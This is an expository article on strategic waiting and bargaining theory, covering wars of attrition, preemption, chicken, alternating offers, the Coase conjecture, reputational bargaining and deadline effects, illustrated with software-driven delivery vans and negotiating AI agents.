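# Strategic waiting and timing among AI systems and between AI systems and people

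## Standoffs, waiting costs and the basic models

Strategic waiting is delay that a party chooses because someone else may act first. Game theorists study it with timing games, in which players mainly decide when to act. The theory began in biology in the 1970s, and economists soon applied it to strikes, price wars and patent races. It now also applies to AI systems, which bargain over contracts, share computing resources and meet other drivers at junctions, and to the firms that build them, which watch one another for signs of slowing down. In a standoff, each party waits for another to give way, and all of them lose by the delay. To concede is to give way, so that the other party gets what it was holding out for.

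Suppose two delivery vans, each driven by a different company's software, enter a narrow alley from opposite ends and meet in the middle. One has to reverse out. The van that drives on keeps a delivery slot worth 100 dollars to its company, and the van that reverses loses its slot. Every minute that neither moves costs each company 2 dollars in late parcels.

### Reasons for standing still

A passer-by who sees two stopped vans cannot tell why they aren't moving. A van's software may be waiting on purpose, because the other van may reverse and that chance is worth the 2 dollars a minute that waiting costs. Most of the theory of standoffs deals with this kind of waiting.

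One van may instead be waiting for information. Suppose its software estimates a 20% chance of roadworks at the far end of the alley, driving into them would cost 80 dollars, and a traffic report in five minutes will show whether they are there. Waiting costs 10 dollars and saves 16 on average, so the van waits. The other van doesn't affect this calculation, so the first van would wait just as long in an empty alley.

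The vans may instead be in deadlock, a state in which no agent can proceed because each waits for something another holds. Each van occupies the stretch of road the other needs, so if both companies programmed their vans to stay put until the vehicle ahead has cleared the road, neither will move until somebody intervenes. This can happen without anyone choosing it, and neither van is waiting because it expects the other to give way first.

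The difference matters to anyone who wants to get the alley moving. If the waiting cost doubles to 4 dollars a minute, the van that was waiting for the traffic report drives on, because waiting would now cost 20 dollars for a benefit of 16. Vans that are trying to outlast each other still wait, but for about half as long. Deadlocked vans stay where they are and lose money twice as fast.

In real standoffs, players often have more than one reason to wait. *Evolving Wars of Attrition* (Gieczewski, 2023) gives the example of two ride-sharing companies that cut prices to drive each other out of business. Both expect to lose money, and neither knows how its market share will change or how much capital it can raise. Each stays in the market partly because its rival may leave and partly because conditions may turn in its favour.

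### The war of attrition

A war of attrition is a timing game in which waiting hurts both sides and the first to concede loses the prize. The biologist Maynard Smith introduced it in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974) to explain animal contests without physical contact, in which the animal that displays longer wins. Each contestant chooses only how long to persist. The contest ends when the loser leaves, so the loser's persistence determines how much the wait hurts each side.

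No fixed waiting time can be a stable plan for both vans. If both plan to wait ten minutes, each has an even chance of the prize and pays 20 dollars, for an expected gain of 30. A van that plans to wait eleven minutes against a ten-minute opponent is certain to win and gains 80. Each van therefore has a reason to plan a slightly longer wait than the other, which pushes the planned times up. But once both plan to wait more than 25 minutes, the wait costs each van more than an even chance of the prize is worth, and a van would do better to reverse immediately.

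What remains is to randomise. The concession rate is the probability per unit of time that a party concedes, given that it has not yet done so. Let V be the value of the prize and c the cost of waiting per minute, the same for both sides, and let k be the first van's concession rate. The second van considers waiting for one more short moment, of length dt. The moment costs it c·dt. With probability k·dt the first van reverses during that moment, and the second collects V. If k·V is greater than c, waiting is profitable and the second van would never reverse. If k·V is smaller than c, the second van would reverse straight away. It is indifferent, and therefore willing to leave its own exit to chance, only when

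k·V = c, so that k = c/V.

The same argument with the vans exchanged gives the second van's rate, which is also c/V. The result is a mixed equilibrium, meaning that both vans randomise and neither can gain by changing its plan while the other keeps to its own. Because the rate never changes and the 80 dollars already spent can't be recovered, a van that has waited forty minutes is in the same position as one that has just arrived.

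With V = 100 and c = 2, each van concedes at a rate of 2% a minute, so it would wait 50 minutes on average if the other never gave way. Since either van can end the standoff by conceding, the combined rate is 4% a minute and the average length is 25 minutes. Each company pays 50 dollars on average, and together they spend 100, the whole value of the prize. Each expects a net gain of zero, because a half chance of winning 100 dollars is worth the 50 it spends waiting. Half of all such standoffs would end within about 17 minutes, but roughly one in eleven would last more than an hour.

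If the waiting cost rises to 4 dollars, each side concedes at a rate of 4% a minute and the average standoff falls to twelve and a half minutes. The two companies still spend 100 dollars between them, so making delay more expensive shortens this kind of standoff without reducing the waste.

Maynard Smith reached the same result by another method. He looked for a distribution of persistence against which every fixed amount of persistence has the same expected payoff, and found the negative exponential, which a constant concession rate produces. He then checked that it is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning roughly that once a population follows it, a rare variant cannot spread. Every variant does equally well against the randomisers, so stability depends on whether a randomiser does better against a variant than the variant does against itself. For a variant that always persists until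 its waiting cost reaches m, the randomiser's advantage is 2V·e^(−m/V) − 3V/2 + m, where V is the value of the prize. This is positive for every m, with a minimum of about 19% of the prize when m is about 0.69V.

V measures the difference between winning and losing. He made this point to explain how the payoff could be zero without animals starving, as they would if they burned as much energy in contests as they won in food. For two birds contesting a territory, V is the difference between breeding there and breeding in the next best place. The vans' 100 dollars should likewise be the difference between keeping the slot and losing it, so if a company could rebook its delivery for 10 dollars, V would be 10 dollars. Much of the practical work in applying the model is estimating V correctly.

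Two of his predictions can be checked by observation. The length of contests should vary a great deal, and a contestant's behaviour should give no hint of how much longer it will continue. He found that a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish by M. J. A. Simpson supported both fairly well. In that study, the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until close to the end. He conceded that the model does not explain the variety of movements in the fishes' display.

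### Announcements and commitments

A contestant has reason to hide how long it intends to wait. An announcement that costs nothing and binds nobody is worthless, since everyone would announce that they will wait for ever. An accurate announcement can harm the contestant that makes it. If a van truthfully reveals that it will wait at most twenty minutes, the other van can wait slightly longer and win a prize of 100 dollars at a cost of about 40 dollars.

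A harder case is a van that can lock itself into waiting sixty minutes and show that it has done so. Outlasting it would cost the other company more than 100 dollars, so the sensible reply is to reverse at once. Maynard Smith pointed out that this move need not benefit the announcer in a population of animals, because opponents that ignore the announcement and keep drawing their waiting times from the exponential distribution hold the announcer to an average gain of zero. That is correct, but an opponent that ignores the announcement loses about 40 dollars on average against a van locked in for an hour, and would have lost nothing by conceding at once. Such indifference may survive evolution if announcers are rare. A party that reads the announcement, believes it and works out the consequences will give way. The benefit of self-binding therefore depends on whether the other side can observe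 it and respond.

A commitment here is a binding restriction that a party puts on its own later choices and that others can verify. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes what this assumption involves in a related setting, where an informed sender tries to influence a receiver through signals. The sender fixes its signalling rule before the game starts, tells the receiver truthfully what it is, and then follows it. Each part can fail separately. A van whose software has an unbreakable sixty-minute rule gains nothing from it if the other van never learns of it, and a van that only claims to have such a rule has made no commitment.

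### Equilibria in which one side concedes at once

The mixed equilibrium is one of many. If the first van plans to wait longer than 50 minutes, the second cannot profit by outlasting it and should reverse immediately. The first van then loses nothing by planning to wait for hours, because it never has to carry out the plan. These two plans form an equilibrium in which the first company gets 100 dollars without any delay. There is also an equilibrium with the roles swapped, in which the first van reverses immediately.

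Even a difference unrelated to either side's strength can select between the two. Maynard Smith supposed that contestants have labels they can both see, such as early arrival and late arrival, and that each contestant is equally likely to get either one. The rule "persist if early, leave if late" is then evolutionarily stable, and it displaces the randomisers. Contestants who follow the rule settle every contest as if by a coin toss, so they collect half the prize on average, while the randomisers get zero. His best illustration came from experiments with hamadryas baboons by the zoologist Hans Kummer. Kummer left a male and an unfamiliar female together for fifteen minutes while a second male watched. When he then let the second male in, the newcomer avoided conflict. Later Kummer reversed the two males' roles with another female, and again the first arrival kept her, so strength cannot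 have been the reason.

The opposite rule, in which the first to arrive leaves, is equally stable mathematically. The two rules cannot coexist in one population, but software from separate companies is not one population. If one company's vans follow the rule that the first to arrive goes first, and the other's follow the opposite rule, both vans will be ready to wait for a very long time in some of their meetings.

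Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, worked out the full set of equilibria for a much more general game, in which waiting costs need not be constant or equal. They call the player who moves first, which here means conceding, the leader and the other player the follower. Three conditions define the game: following always pays more than leading at the same moment, following pays more than a tie, and the return to leading falls over time. So each player would like the other to move, but a player who has to move first would rather do it sooner.

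With no end date, the vans' standoff has a continuous family of mixed equilibria. One van reverses at the very start with some probability p, and if it does not, each van then has a 2% chance of reversing per minute, as before. The company whose van might reverse at the start expects to gain nothing, and the other expects 100·p dollars. Only one van can have a chance of reversing at the start, because if both did, each would do better to wait an instant in case the other reversed. As p rises from 0 to 1, the average delay falls from 25 minutes to zero. The theory therefore allows anything from instant settlement to the loss of the whole prize, and the outcome depends on expectations that lie outside the model.

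If a standoff has a fixed end date, and both sides would do better at that date than by conceding at the start, there is an equilibrium in which both wait for it. Hendricks and colleagues found that in most economic applications with a finite horizon, mixed equilibria exist only if the return to conceding falls to the level of the final payoff at exactly the same moment for both sides. That is likely only when the two sides are alike.

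### The stronger side gives way sooner

In the formula k = c/V, the first van's concession rate k depends on the second van's cost c and prize V, because the rate has to keep the second van indifferent between waiting and conceding. This oddity is hidden when the stakes are equal, because c and V are then the same for both vans.

Suppose the slot is worth 200 dollars to the first company and 100 to the second, and waiting costs each of them 2 dollars a minute. The first company must concede at a rate of 2/100, or 2% a minute, to keep the second indifferent between waiting and conceding. The second must concede at only 2/200, or 1% a minute, to keep the first indifferent. The company that values the slot twice as much therefore concedes twice as fast and loses two standoffs out of three. The average standoff lasts 33 minutes and costs the companies about 133 dollars between them, and again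 neither expects any net gain. If the slot were worth 1,000 dollars to the first company, it would win only about one time in eleven. Gieczewski notes a similar result for waiting costs. When the prizes are equal, a player's chance of winning is its own cost divided by the sum of the two costs, so a higher cost makes a player more likely to win.

Few theorists accept this as a forecast. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls the mixed equilibrium "quirky". He reports that Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson found it troubling in 1989 and proposed that the weaker player should concede immediately. Gieczewski considers it sensible to focus on the mixed equilibrium only when the players are symmetric. The equilibrium is logically sound, but there is no reason within it for a party with more at stake to adopt the exact concession rate that leaves its rival indifferent.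 When the two sides differ visibly, one would expect them to use that difference as a label, as the baboons did, because it is an obvious one.

Small changes to the game support that expectation. In Myatt's version, a player that means to quit has a small probability of failing to do so. The game then has a single equilibrium, and as that probability shrinks towards zero, the side that looks weaker beforehand almost always quits at once. Gieczewski obtained a similar result without stubborn players, by letting the costs of fighting drift randomly in full view of both sides. Each side gives up when conditions become bad enough for it, and between the two thresholds both fight on in the hope that conditions will shift in their favour. If conditions change very slowly and one side has the better ratio of cost to prize, the other surrenders immediately. Evenly matched sides still fight, but under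 symmetric conditions the fight consumes about half the prize, rather than all of it as in the mixed equilibrium.

The two accounts also predict different distributions of standoff lengths. If concession rates are constant, short standoffs are the most common and longer ones become steadily rarer. If standoffs end because conditions shift, few end right away, since conditions take time to change, and the typical length is intermediate. Researchers could distinguish these patterns with a long enough log of standoffs between software agents. A cluster of standoffs that never end without outside help would suggest deadlock.

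### When moving first pays

A preemption game is a timing game in which moving first is an advantage, so each side is pushed to act early. Hendricks and colleagues distinguish it from a war of attrition by comparing the return to leading with the return to following at each moment. If leading has the higher return, each side wants to move just before the other. If following has the higher return and the return to leading is falling, each side waits for the other and loses by the delay. If following has the higher return but the return to leading is still rising, neither side loses by waiting yet, and there is no standoff until the rise stops.

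Preemption also creates waste, because the first move comes too early. Take two firms that can each launch a product. The first to launch earns 10 million dollars for every month it has spent on preparation, up to 100 million at month ten, and the other firm earns 30 million whatever the date. Both would like the first launch to come at month ten. But if one firm plans to launch then, the other does better to launch a day earlier, which gives the first firm a reason to go a day earlier still. The undercutting stops at month three, when the first to launch earns 30 million, the same as the other firm. Each firm therefore earns 30 million, though tossing a coin for the right to launch first at month ten would have earned each an average of 65 million.

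The same rivals can face both problems at different times. Hendricks and colleagues describe a model of firms adopting a new technology. At first, the return to leading rises and exceeds the return to following, so each firm has an incentive to adopt before its rivals. Later, the return to leading falls below the return to following, and the firm that moves second has the advantage. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find a related shift among AI developers. While the danger from further development is small relative to the profits, each firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. Once the danger is large enough, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops. If news of a stop then travels slowly, the firms are in a war of attrition over who stops first.

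Chicken is a game in which each side wants the other to yield and the worst result for both comes when neither does. It resembles a war of attrition in which each side makes only one decision. Suppose the vans drive towards each other at speed. A van that brakes gets nothing, a van that holds its course while the other brakes gets 100 dollars, and if both hold they collide and lose 400 each. In two equilibria, one van holds and the other brakes. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each holds with probability 20%, since a 20% risk of losing 400 exactly offsets an 80% chance of gaining 100. Collisions then occur in 4% of encounters.

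The mixed equilibrium is odd here too, because the company with more to lose holds more often. If a collision would cost the second company 900 dollars, the first van's chance of holding must fall to 10% to keep the second indifferent, while the second van still holds 20% of the time. A van waiting in the alley can give way after twenty minutes, at a loss of 40 dollars, but in chicken a van that has collided has no later chance to brake. This makes commitment more powerful in chicken, because a driver who sees that the other van cannot brake has no sensible option except to brake. It also makes commitment more dangerous, because two vans that lock their course in the same second will crash.

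### Bargaining by alternating offers

In all these games, one side wins the whole prize. The two companies might do better to split it, with one van reversing and the other van's owner paying for the trouble. Myatt observes that a war of attrition is itself a bargaining game in which the proposals are fixed and only one side has to give in to make a deal. Allowing the proposals to vary changes the predictions considerably.

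Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) models two players dividing a pie of size 1. One proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses. A player who refuses makes the next proposal, and there is no limit on the number of rounds. The players dislike delay, which is usually expressed as a discount factor, the fraction of its value that a gain keeps when it comes one round later. With a factor of 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now. A higher factor means more patience.

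The solution needs only that nobody makes or believes a threat that it would not be worth carrying out. Write d1 for the first proposer's discount factor and d2 for the responder's. Let x be the share the first player gets when it proposes, and y the share the second player gets when the second player proposes. A responder who refuses can expect y one round later, which is worth d2·y today. The first player therefore offers exactly that much and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − d2·y. By the same reasoning in the other direction, y = 1 − d1·x. Putting one equation into the other gives

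x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2).

The responder accepts in the first round because refusing would bring nothing better. Later rounds never take place, but they still determine the split because they set what each side could expect from refusing.

When both sides have a factor of 0.9, the proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or 53%, which is three points more than an even split because it proposes first. If the proposer's factor is 0.95 and the responder's is still 0.9, the proposer gets 0.1/0.145, or 69%. If the less patient party proposes instead, it gets 34% and the more patient one gets 66%. Proposing first therefore adds about three points to the patient party's share, while its slightly greater patience adds about 16. If there is only one round, the responder gets nothing by refusing, so the proposer can take everything.

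Each factor applies to one round, which can last an hour or a millisecond. When agents exchange offers very quickly, both factors are close to 1 and the advantage of making the first offer almost disappears, but the advantage of patience remains. If each round in the example above is split into a thousand shorter ones, the party whose factor was 0.95 gets about 67%, whoever makes the first offer.

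Rubinstein also examined players who pay a fixed cost for each round, which is closer to the vans' 2 dollars a minute. If the first proposer has the lower cost, the only equilibrium gives it the entire pie, however small the difference. A responder that refused could gain at most the proposer's cost of delay in the next round, and would pay more than that to get there, so it accepts at once. In the mixed equilibrium of the war of attrition, the party with the lower cost would have lost more than half of the time, after a delay that used up the prize's value.

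Alternating offers remove the waste and the weaker side's perverse advantage, but only by assuming that the parties can propose any division, can carry it out once they agree, and know exactly how patient the other is. Under those conditions, patience sets the split in the first round, so a strike, a price war or a twenty-minute silence in an alley should never happen. Myatt argues that the war of attrition cannot explain delay by itself either, because the side that looks weaker should leave at once.

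## Why bargainers delay: private information, stubbornness and deadlines

Strikes, lawsuits and wars are hard to reconcile with Rubinstein's prediction of immediate agreement. Wolitzky (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, observes that many if not most negotiations involve some delay, and gives incomplete information as a leading explanation. A bargainer may not know what a deal is worth to the other side, or may suspect that the other side will never lower its demand. A deadline can also cause delay by making the last minutes of a negotiation matter more than all the hours before.

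### A seller who cannot see the buyer's value

Suppose a seller has a used bicycle that is worth nothing to her. The only buyer values it at either $100 or $40, with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. Each round, the seller names a price, and the buyer accepts it or waits for the next one. Both have a discount factor of 0.9.

The seller can ask 40 dollars and sell at once, or start higher and drop to 40 if the buyer refuses. A buyer who values the item at 100 and expects a price of 40 in the next round would gain 60 by waiting. Each round of delay reduces the value of money by a tenth, so that gain is worth 54 today, and this buyer will pay up to 46 now. A buyer who values the item at 40 refuses 46. The seller infers the lower value from the refusal, asks 40 in the second round and sells. Half the time she gets 46 immediately, and otherwise she gets 40 a round later, which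 is worth 36 today. Her average is 41, one dollar more than she gets by selling at once.

With a discount factor of 0.5, the high-value buyer loses much more by waiting. A gain of 60 in the next round is worth only 30 today, so the seller can ask for 70 in the first round. She earns half of 70 plus half of 20, or 45. For any discount factor d, the first price is 100 − 60d and the seller's average is 50 − 10d. Impatience helps the seller even though she is impatient too, because the buyer's impatience lets her charge more at first.

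The low-value buyer cannot get a quicker deal by saying that the bicycle is worth only 40 to him, because a high-value buyer would say the same. If the seller dropped her price for anyone who said so, she would sell to everyone at 40. Waiting is more convincing than talk because the high-value buyer loses more by it. The low-value buyer pays his full value in either round, so he loses nothing by the delay. The seller loses 4 dollars in half of all sales at a factor of 0.9, or 20 dollars at a factor of 0.5. She accepts that loss to get the higher price in the other half.

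Economists call this screening. It depends on the skimming property, which means that if a buyer is willing to accept a price, every buyer with a higher value is certain to accept it. Wolitzky proves this for any distribution of values. Each refusal therefore lowers the seller's estimate of the buyer's value, and she lowers her price. If the chance of the high value were below 40%, screening wouldn't be worthwhile, and this seller would ask 40 immediately, whatever the discount factor. If the chance were 90%, she would start higher and come down in more steps.

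Field data fit the broad idea. Wolitzky cites studies of union contracts in which strikes were longer and more frequent where there was more uncertainty about private information. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Backus and others of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, in which sellers' offers fell, buyers' offers rose, and more patient buyers got lower prices. Bergemann and colleagues also ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading language models, in which neither side could see the other's limit. The best performer opened far above cost and then conceded gradually, and it had the largest share of the gains and the highest rate of deals. A cautious model that conceded readily had the smallest share and the lowest rate of deals as a buyer. The best performer bargained as the bicycle seller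 does, but five models are too few to separate the effect of patience from that of general competence.

### Why faster offers shorten the wait

If the seller could commit to a price of 100, she would sell half the time and earn 50 on average. Without that commitment, once a buyer has refused, she would rather sell for 40 than keep the bicycle. The buyer knows this and holds out for the lower price.

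Ronald Coase raised the problem in 1972 with the example of the United States government selling federal land. As the only seller, the government might expect to charge a monopoly price. But after the first sales it would be tempted to cut the price for the remaining buyers, so early buyers would wait for the cut. The Coase conjecture is that as the time between offers approaches zero, the price falls at once to what the buyer with the lowest value will pay, and delay disappears.

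Suppose the factor of 0.9 in the bicycle example applies to a day. If the seller makes one offer a day, she starts at 46, and the low-value buyer waits a day. If she makes one offer an hour, the hourly factor is about 0.996. The high-value buyer will then pay only about 40.26 to avoid the wait, the seller earns about 40.04, and the low-value buyer waits only an hour. The seller loses almost all the benefit of screening because she can change her price quickly.

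Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson proved a general version in 1986, and Wolitzky sketches why it holds. Suppose offers come very fast and the seller still expects a substantial profit from future sales. With so many rounds in a short time, in some of them she must sell to almost nobody. If she skipped the price for such a round and went straight to the next one, she would get all her remaining profit a little sooner. She would lose only a tiny amount on the few buyers who would have paid the skipped price, because they would have waited if the next price had been much lower. She therefore gains by skipping until there is hardly any profit left to bring forward.

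The effect can be large when values vary widely. Wolitzky works through a case from Sobel and Takahashi (1983) in which the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, say 100 dollars. A seller who could commit to a price would ask 50 dollars. Without commitment, she starts at about 24 dollars when the discount factor is 0.9 and about 9 dollars when it is 0.99, which corresponds to making roughly ten offers in the time that one took before.

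This second case also has other equilibria. No profitable price guarantees the seller a sale, so the bargaining has no natural last round, and buyers' expectations can keep the price up. If buyers treat any quick price cut as a sign that the price is about to collapse, the seller has a reason to cut slowly. Ausubel and Deneckere showed in 1989 that a patient seller can then earn almost any amount between nothing and the full monopoly profit, which is 25 dollars here. The proof by Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson excludes such equilibria by assuming that a buyer's response to a new lowest price doesn't depend on earlier prices. The bicycle example doesn't need this assumption because its lowest value of 40 is well above the seller's cost, so the players can work backwards from a final round in which a sale is certain.

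The conjecture is also sensitive to the buyer's outside option, which is what the buyer gets if bargaining ends without agreement. Suppose the buyer can leave and gain 5 dollars elsewhere. If anyone stayed for a second round, the seller would never offer the lowest-value buyer among them a gain of more than 5 dollars, so that buyer would do better to leave today. The same reasoning then applies to the next-lowest value, and so on until nobody waits and the seller has no reason to lower her price. Fanning (2022), discussing this result by Board and Pycia, explains that the seller can then name any price in the first round as if she were committed to it. The bicycle seller asks 95 dollars and the low-value buyer leaves, so there is no delay, but half the time a worthwhile sale never happens.

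### Bargainers who may never lower their demand

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) attributes delay to uncertainty about how the opponent will behave, rather than about how much it values what is at stake. Each party may be a stubborn type, which never lowers its demand or never stops, whatever the consequences. In Abreu and Gul's model, a stubborn type always demands the same share and rejects anything less. They call such types irrational, though a negotiator with a fixed mandate would act the same way, as would an AI developer that kept going whatever its rivals did. An ordinary party can imitate a stubborn one in the hope that the other side gives in.

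Suppose two former business partners have sold their firm, and the money stays in a blocked account until they agree how to divide it. Party i demands a fraction a_i and party j demands a_j, and the two demands add up to more than 1. Party j discounts the future at a rate r_j per day. If j concedes now, it receives what i's demand leaves, 1 − a_i. Waiting for a short moment dt costs j the interest on that amount, r_j(1 − a_i)·dt. If i has a concession rate of k_i, then i concedes during that moment with probability k_i·dt, and j receives a_j instead of 1 − a_i, which is a_i + a_j − 1 more. Party j is willing to leave its own concession to chance only if the cost and the expected gain are equal, so

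k_i = r_j(1 − a_i) / (a_i + a_j − 1).

This is the earlier war-of-attrition formula, the cost of waiting divided by the value of the prize, but the prize is now the overlap between the two demands. If both partners demand 60% and discount at 10% a day, each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2, or 20% a day.

The possibility of stubbornness changes how such a standoff ends. Each day that a party doesn't concede, it looks more likely to be stubborn, because ordinary parties keep conceding. If a party starts with a 10% chance of being stubborn and concedes at a rate of 20% a day, its opponent will be certain it is stubborn if it is still holding out after 11.5 days. If the initial chance is 1%, this takes 23 days. The number of days is −ln(z)/k, where z is the initial chance of stubbornness and k is the daily concession rate.

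In equilibrium, both parties must reach certainty at the same moment. Suppose the first partner reached it earlier. The second, if it were an ordinary party, would then have no reason to hold out and would concede immediately. But the first partner would foresee this and stop conceding shortly before that moment to collect the prize, so it would not maintain the steady concession rate of 20% a day that the equilibrium requires.

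The two times can match only if the second partner sometimes concedes at the very start. Its chance of being stubborn begins at 1% and has to reach the first partner's 10%. If it concedes at once with probability 90%, its chance of being stubborn in the remaining cases is 10%, and the two reputations then rise together. As with the vans, only one side can have a chance of conceding at the start. An ordinary first partner expects 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40%, or 58% of the money, and an ordinary second partner expects 40%, so only 2% is wasted. If both had started at 10%, neither would concede at the start, each would expect 40%, and delay would waste a fifth of the money.

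Adding stubborn types reduces the many equilibria of the classic war of attrition to one. It also removes the odd prediction that the side with more at stake usually loses. In the example of the two vans in the alley, suppose the slot is worth twice as much to the first company as to the second, and each van has a one in a thousand chance of running software that never reverses. The first van concedes at a higher rate, so its reputation for stubbornness grows faster while it holds out. To make up the difference, the second van has to reverse at the start with a probability of about 97%.

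Small demands are an advantage for the same reason. In *Reputational Bargaining*, Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) list what makes a party strong in this game: a higher initial chance of being stubborn, more patience and a smaller demand. If the first partner demands 60% and the second 70%, the formula gives concession rates of about 13% and 10% a day. The second partner then concedes at once 68% of the time if each side has a 1% chance of being stubborn, and 97% of the time if that chance is one in a million. When stubbornness is rarer, each side takes longer to become certain that the other is stubborn, so a given difference in concession rates has more effect.

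Abreu and Gul then let the parties choose which stubborn demand to imitate. When many demands are possible and the chance of stubbornness approaches zero at the same pace on both sides, delay disappears. Each party's share approaches the other's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. A party that discounts at 5% a day gets two-thirds of the money from one that discounts at 10%. Rubinstein's model gives the same split when offers are frequent. It hardly matters who makes offers or in what order, as long as both can make them often. An ordinary party that changes its demand shows that it isn't stubborn and then gives in almost immediately.

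### How much depends on the assumed types

The unique answer can depend heavily on probabilities that nobody can measure. In an extreme case that Gieczewski points out, one side has an arbitrarily small chance of being stubborn and the other has none, so the second must surrender immediately. He also proposes a way to tell a reputational standoff from one in which both sides are waiting for conditions to change. If a company in a price war credibly published its accounts, a war caused by doubts about its resolve could end at once, but one caused by uncertainty about the future would continue.

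Fanning and Wolitzky describe several variations that change the result. In a model by Kambe, both parties start out ordinary, and each may then become stuck with the demand it has just made. With equal patience and the same 10% and 1% chances as before, the parties would make compatible demands of two-thirds and one-third and settle without delay. In another variation, some parties announce a firm demand and imitate a stubborn type for a long time, but eventually accept anything. If these bluffers are more common than truly stubborn types, the other side benefits from waiting for them to give in, and a tough announcement becomes much less useful.

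Outside options can remove the reason to pretend to be stubborn. Suppose either bargainer can go to an arbitrator who would award each of them 45%. A bargainer who became convinced that the other was stubborn would do so rather than concede to a demand for 60%, which would leave only 40%. An ordinary bargainer therefore gains nothing by looking stubborn. Compte and Jehiel showed in 2002 that bargainers then settle immediately on the terms they would have reached without any stubborn types, here an even split. As Fanning and Wolitzky note, this matters most when the only stubborn demands are aggressive ones. An outside option of 45% wouldn't deter a bargainer from accepting the 48% left by a demand for 52%.

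*Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) studies a seller facing a buyer with a private value and a private outside option, when either side may be committed to a fixed price. With many possible values and fixed prices, as the chance of commitment approaches zero, the seller's price is below the larger of the lowest outside option and half the lowest value. If the lowest outside option were 5 dollars and the lowest value were 40 dollars, the price would be below 20 dollars. In Board and Pycia's version, the seller could charge as if she could commit to a price, so a small chance of stubbornness restores much of the buyer's advantage. The buyer still accepts or leaves without delay.

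### Agreement at the last minute

These models have no deadline, but many negotiations do. In one sample of court cases that Williams examined in 1983, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of trial. Court cases alone are poor evidence that deadlines cause late settlements, because lawyers also learn new information and costs rise as the trial approaches. Laboratory experiments remove those complications.

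In an early example described by Fanning and Wolitzky, Roth and Malouf (1979) had pairs of people divide the chances of winning a money prize. The two exchanged proposals and free-form messages by computer, and had to agree before a deadline. When each could win the same amount, they always split the chances equally. When one could win three times as much as the other, agreements clustered around equal chances and around a 75% chance for the person with the smaller prize, which made their expected winnings equal. Agreements came shortly before the deadline, and some pairs never agreed.

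Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) studied when people reach agreement in experiments where they could make offers freely until time ran out. They found that agreements bunched near the end, and that this pattern varied far less with the bargaining conditions than other aspects of the outcome did, such as the terms people agreed on. One particular set of payoffs would therefore not be enough to explain it.

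Bargainers may delay because the last offer is powerful. If they lose nothing by waiting and one of them makes a final offer just before time runs out, the other can only accept it or get nothing. Suppose each thinks they have a 70% chance of making that offer and taking everything. Each then expects to get 70% on average by waiting, and no early division can give both of them that much. Both wait because they are optimistic, though at least one of them is wrong about the odds. The incentive to wait is weaker when nobody knows exactly when the talks will end, because any delay then risks losing everything.

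Private information can also explain delay, because a deadline can have the same effect as a commitment. Suppose the bicycle buyer is leaving town on Friday, and neither side loses much by waiting until then. If the seller still thinks both values equally likely on Friday, she asks 100, since an even chance of 100 is better than a certain 40. A high-value buyer accepts because there will be no lower price later. The seller can therefore earn about 50 on average by asking too much all week, and a low-value buyer leaves without the bicycle. Wolitzky lists several models of this kind in which the probability of agreement jumps at the deadline.

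A third explanation is reputation for stubbornness. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) studies parties who imitate stubborn types and are uncertain about exactly when the deadline will arrive. They concede at a rate proportional to the cost of delay, which rises sharply once the talks may collapse at any moment. Suppose the former partners each demand 60%, discount at 1% a day and have a 1% chance of being stubborn, and a court will freeze the money at some unknown moment on the tenth day. For the first nine days, each concedes at a rate of 2% a day, and about 30% of such disputes settle. On the tenth day, the concession rate jumps a hundredfold and keeps rising. About 56% of disputes settle that day, and in the remaining 14% the money is frozen first. If one partner were weaker, there would also be a burst of agreements at the start, followed by a lull.

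A deadline can also change who benefits. Fanning found that when stubborn types have fixed demands and are very rare, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, however impatient each side is. This solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which means an even split for two parties who care only about their expected share of the money. The more patient partner therefore gets about half instead of the two-thirds it got in talks without an end date, because the risk of collapse, which both face equally, outweighs the difference in their patience.

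These explanations make different predictions about uncertain deadlines. Bunching should weaken if it comes from a fight over the last word, but it can survive if it comes from a reputation for stubbornness. The early experiments used fixed deadlines, so they cannot show which explanation is right, though one result hints at stubbornness. Fanning and Wolitzky suggest that the two popular divisions in Roth and Malouf's experiment reflect two ideas of fairness, and that people may refuse to give way when they think their demand is fair.

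### Laboratory tests

Researchers can test the reputational theory by introducing stubborn opponents themselves and telling everyone how common they are. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2014), in *Bargaining and reputation*, did this by sometimes pairing people with a computer that never moved from a fixed demand. Both sides first stated a demand, and then each could concede at any time. Participants didn't know whether their opponent was a person or the computer. They made the computer's demand more often than people in a control group where every opponent was human, so they seem to have understood the advantage of being mistaken for the computer.

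The details fit Abreu and Gul's theory less well. Many people asked for an even split instead of imitating the computer, and delays were longer than the theory predicts. Embrey and colleagues also found that some people opened by asking only for what the stubborn demand left them, which ordinary parties in the theory have no reason to do so early. Abreu and Sethi had predicted such types on evolutionary grounds in 2003. If careful reasoning takes some effort, simple rules of behaviour can survive alongside it, but a population with a type that always demands 60% must then also contain one that always demands 40%.

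Outside options have had less effect in the laboratory than theory predicts. Heggedal and colleagues added them to a similar experiment, and people imitated the stubborn computers less, as Compte and Jehiel's argument implies. But bargaining was no more efficient, because people took their outside options too often. Chang and Kim tested the seller's problem and found that both sides earned about the same whether or not the buyer had an outside option. Some buyers turned down the current price hoping for a lower one, although in theory the price should never fall. Chang and Kim showed that even a tiny fraction of such buyers eliminates the difference that theory predicts.

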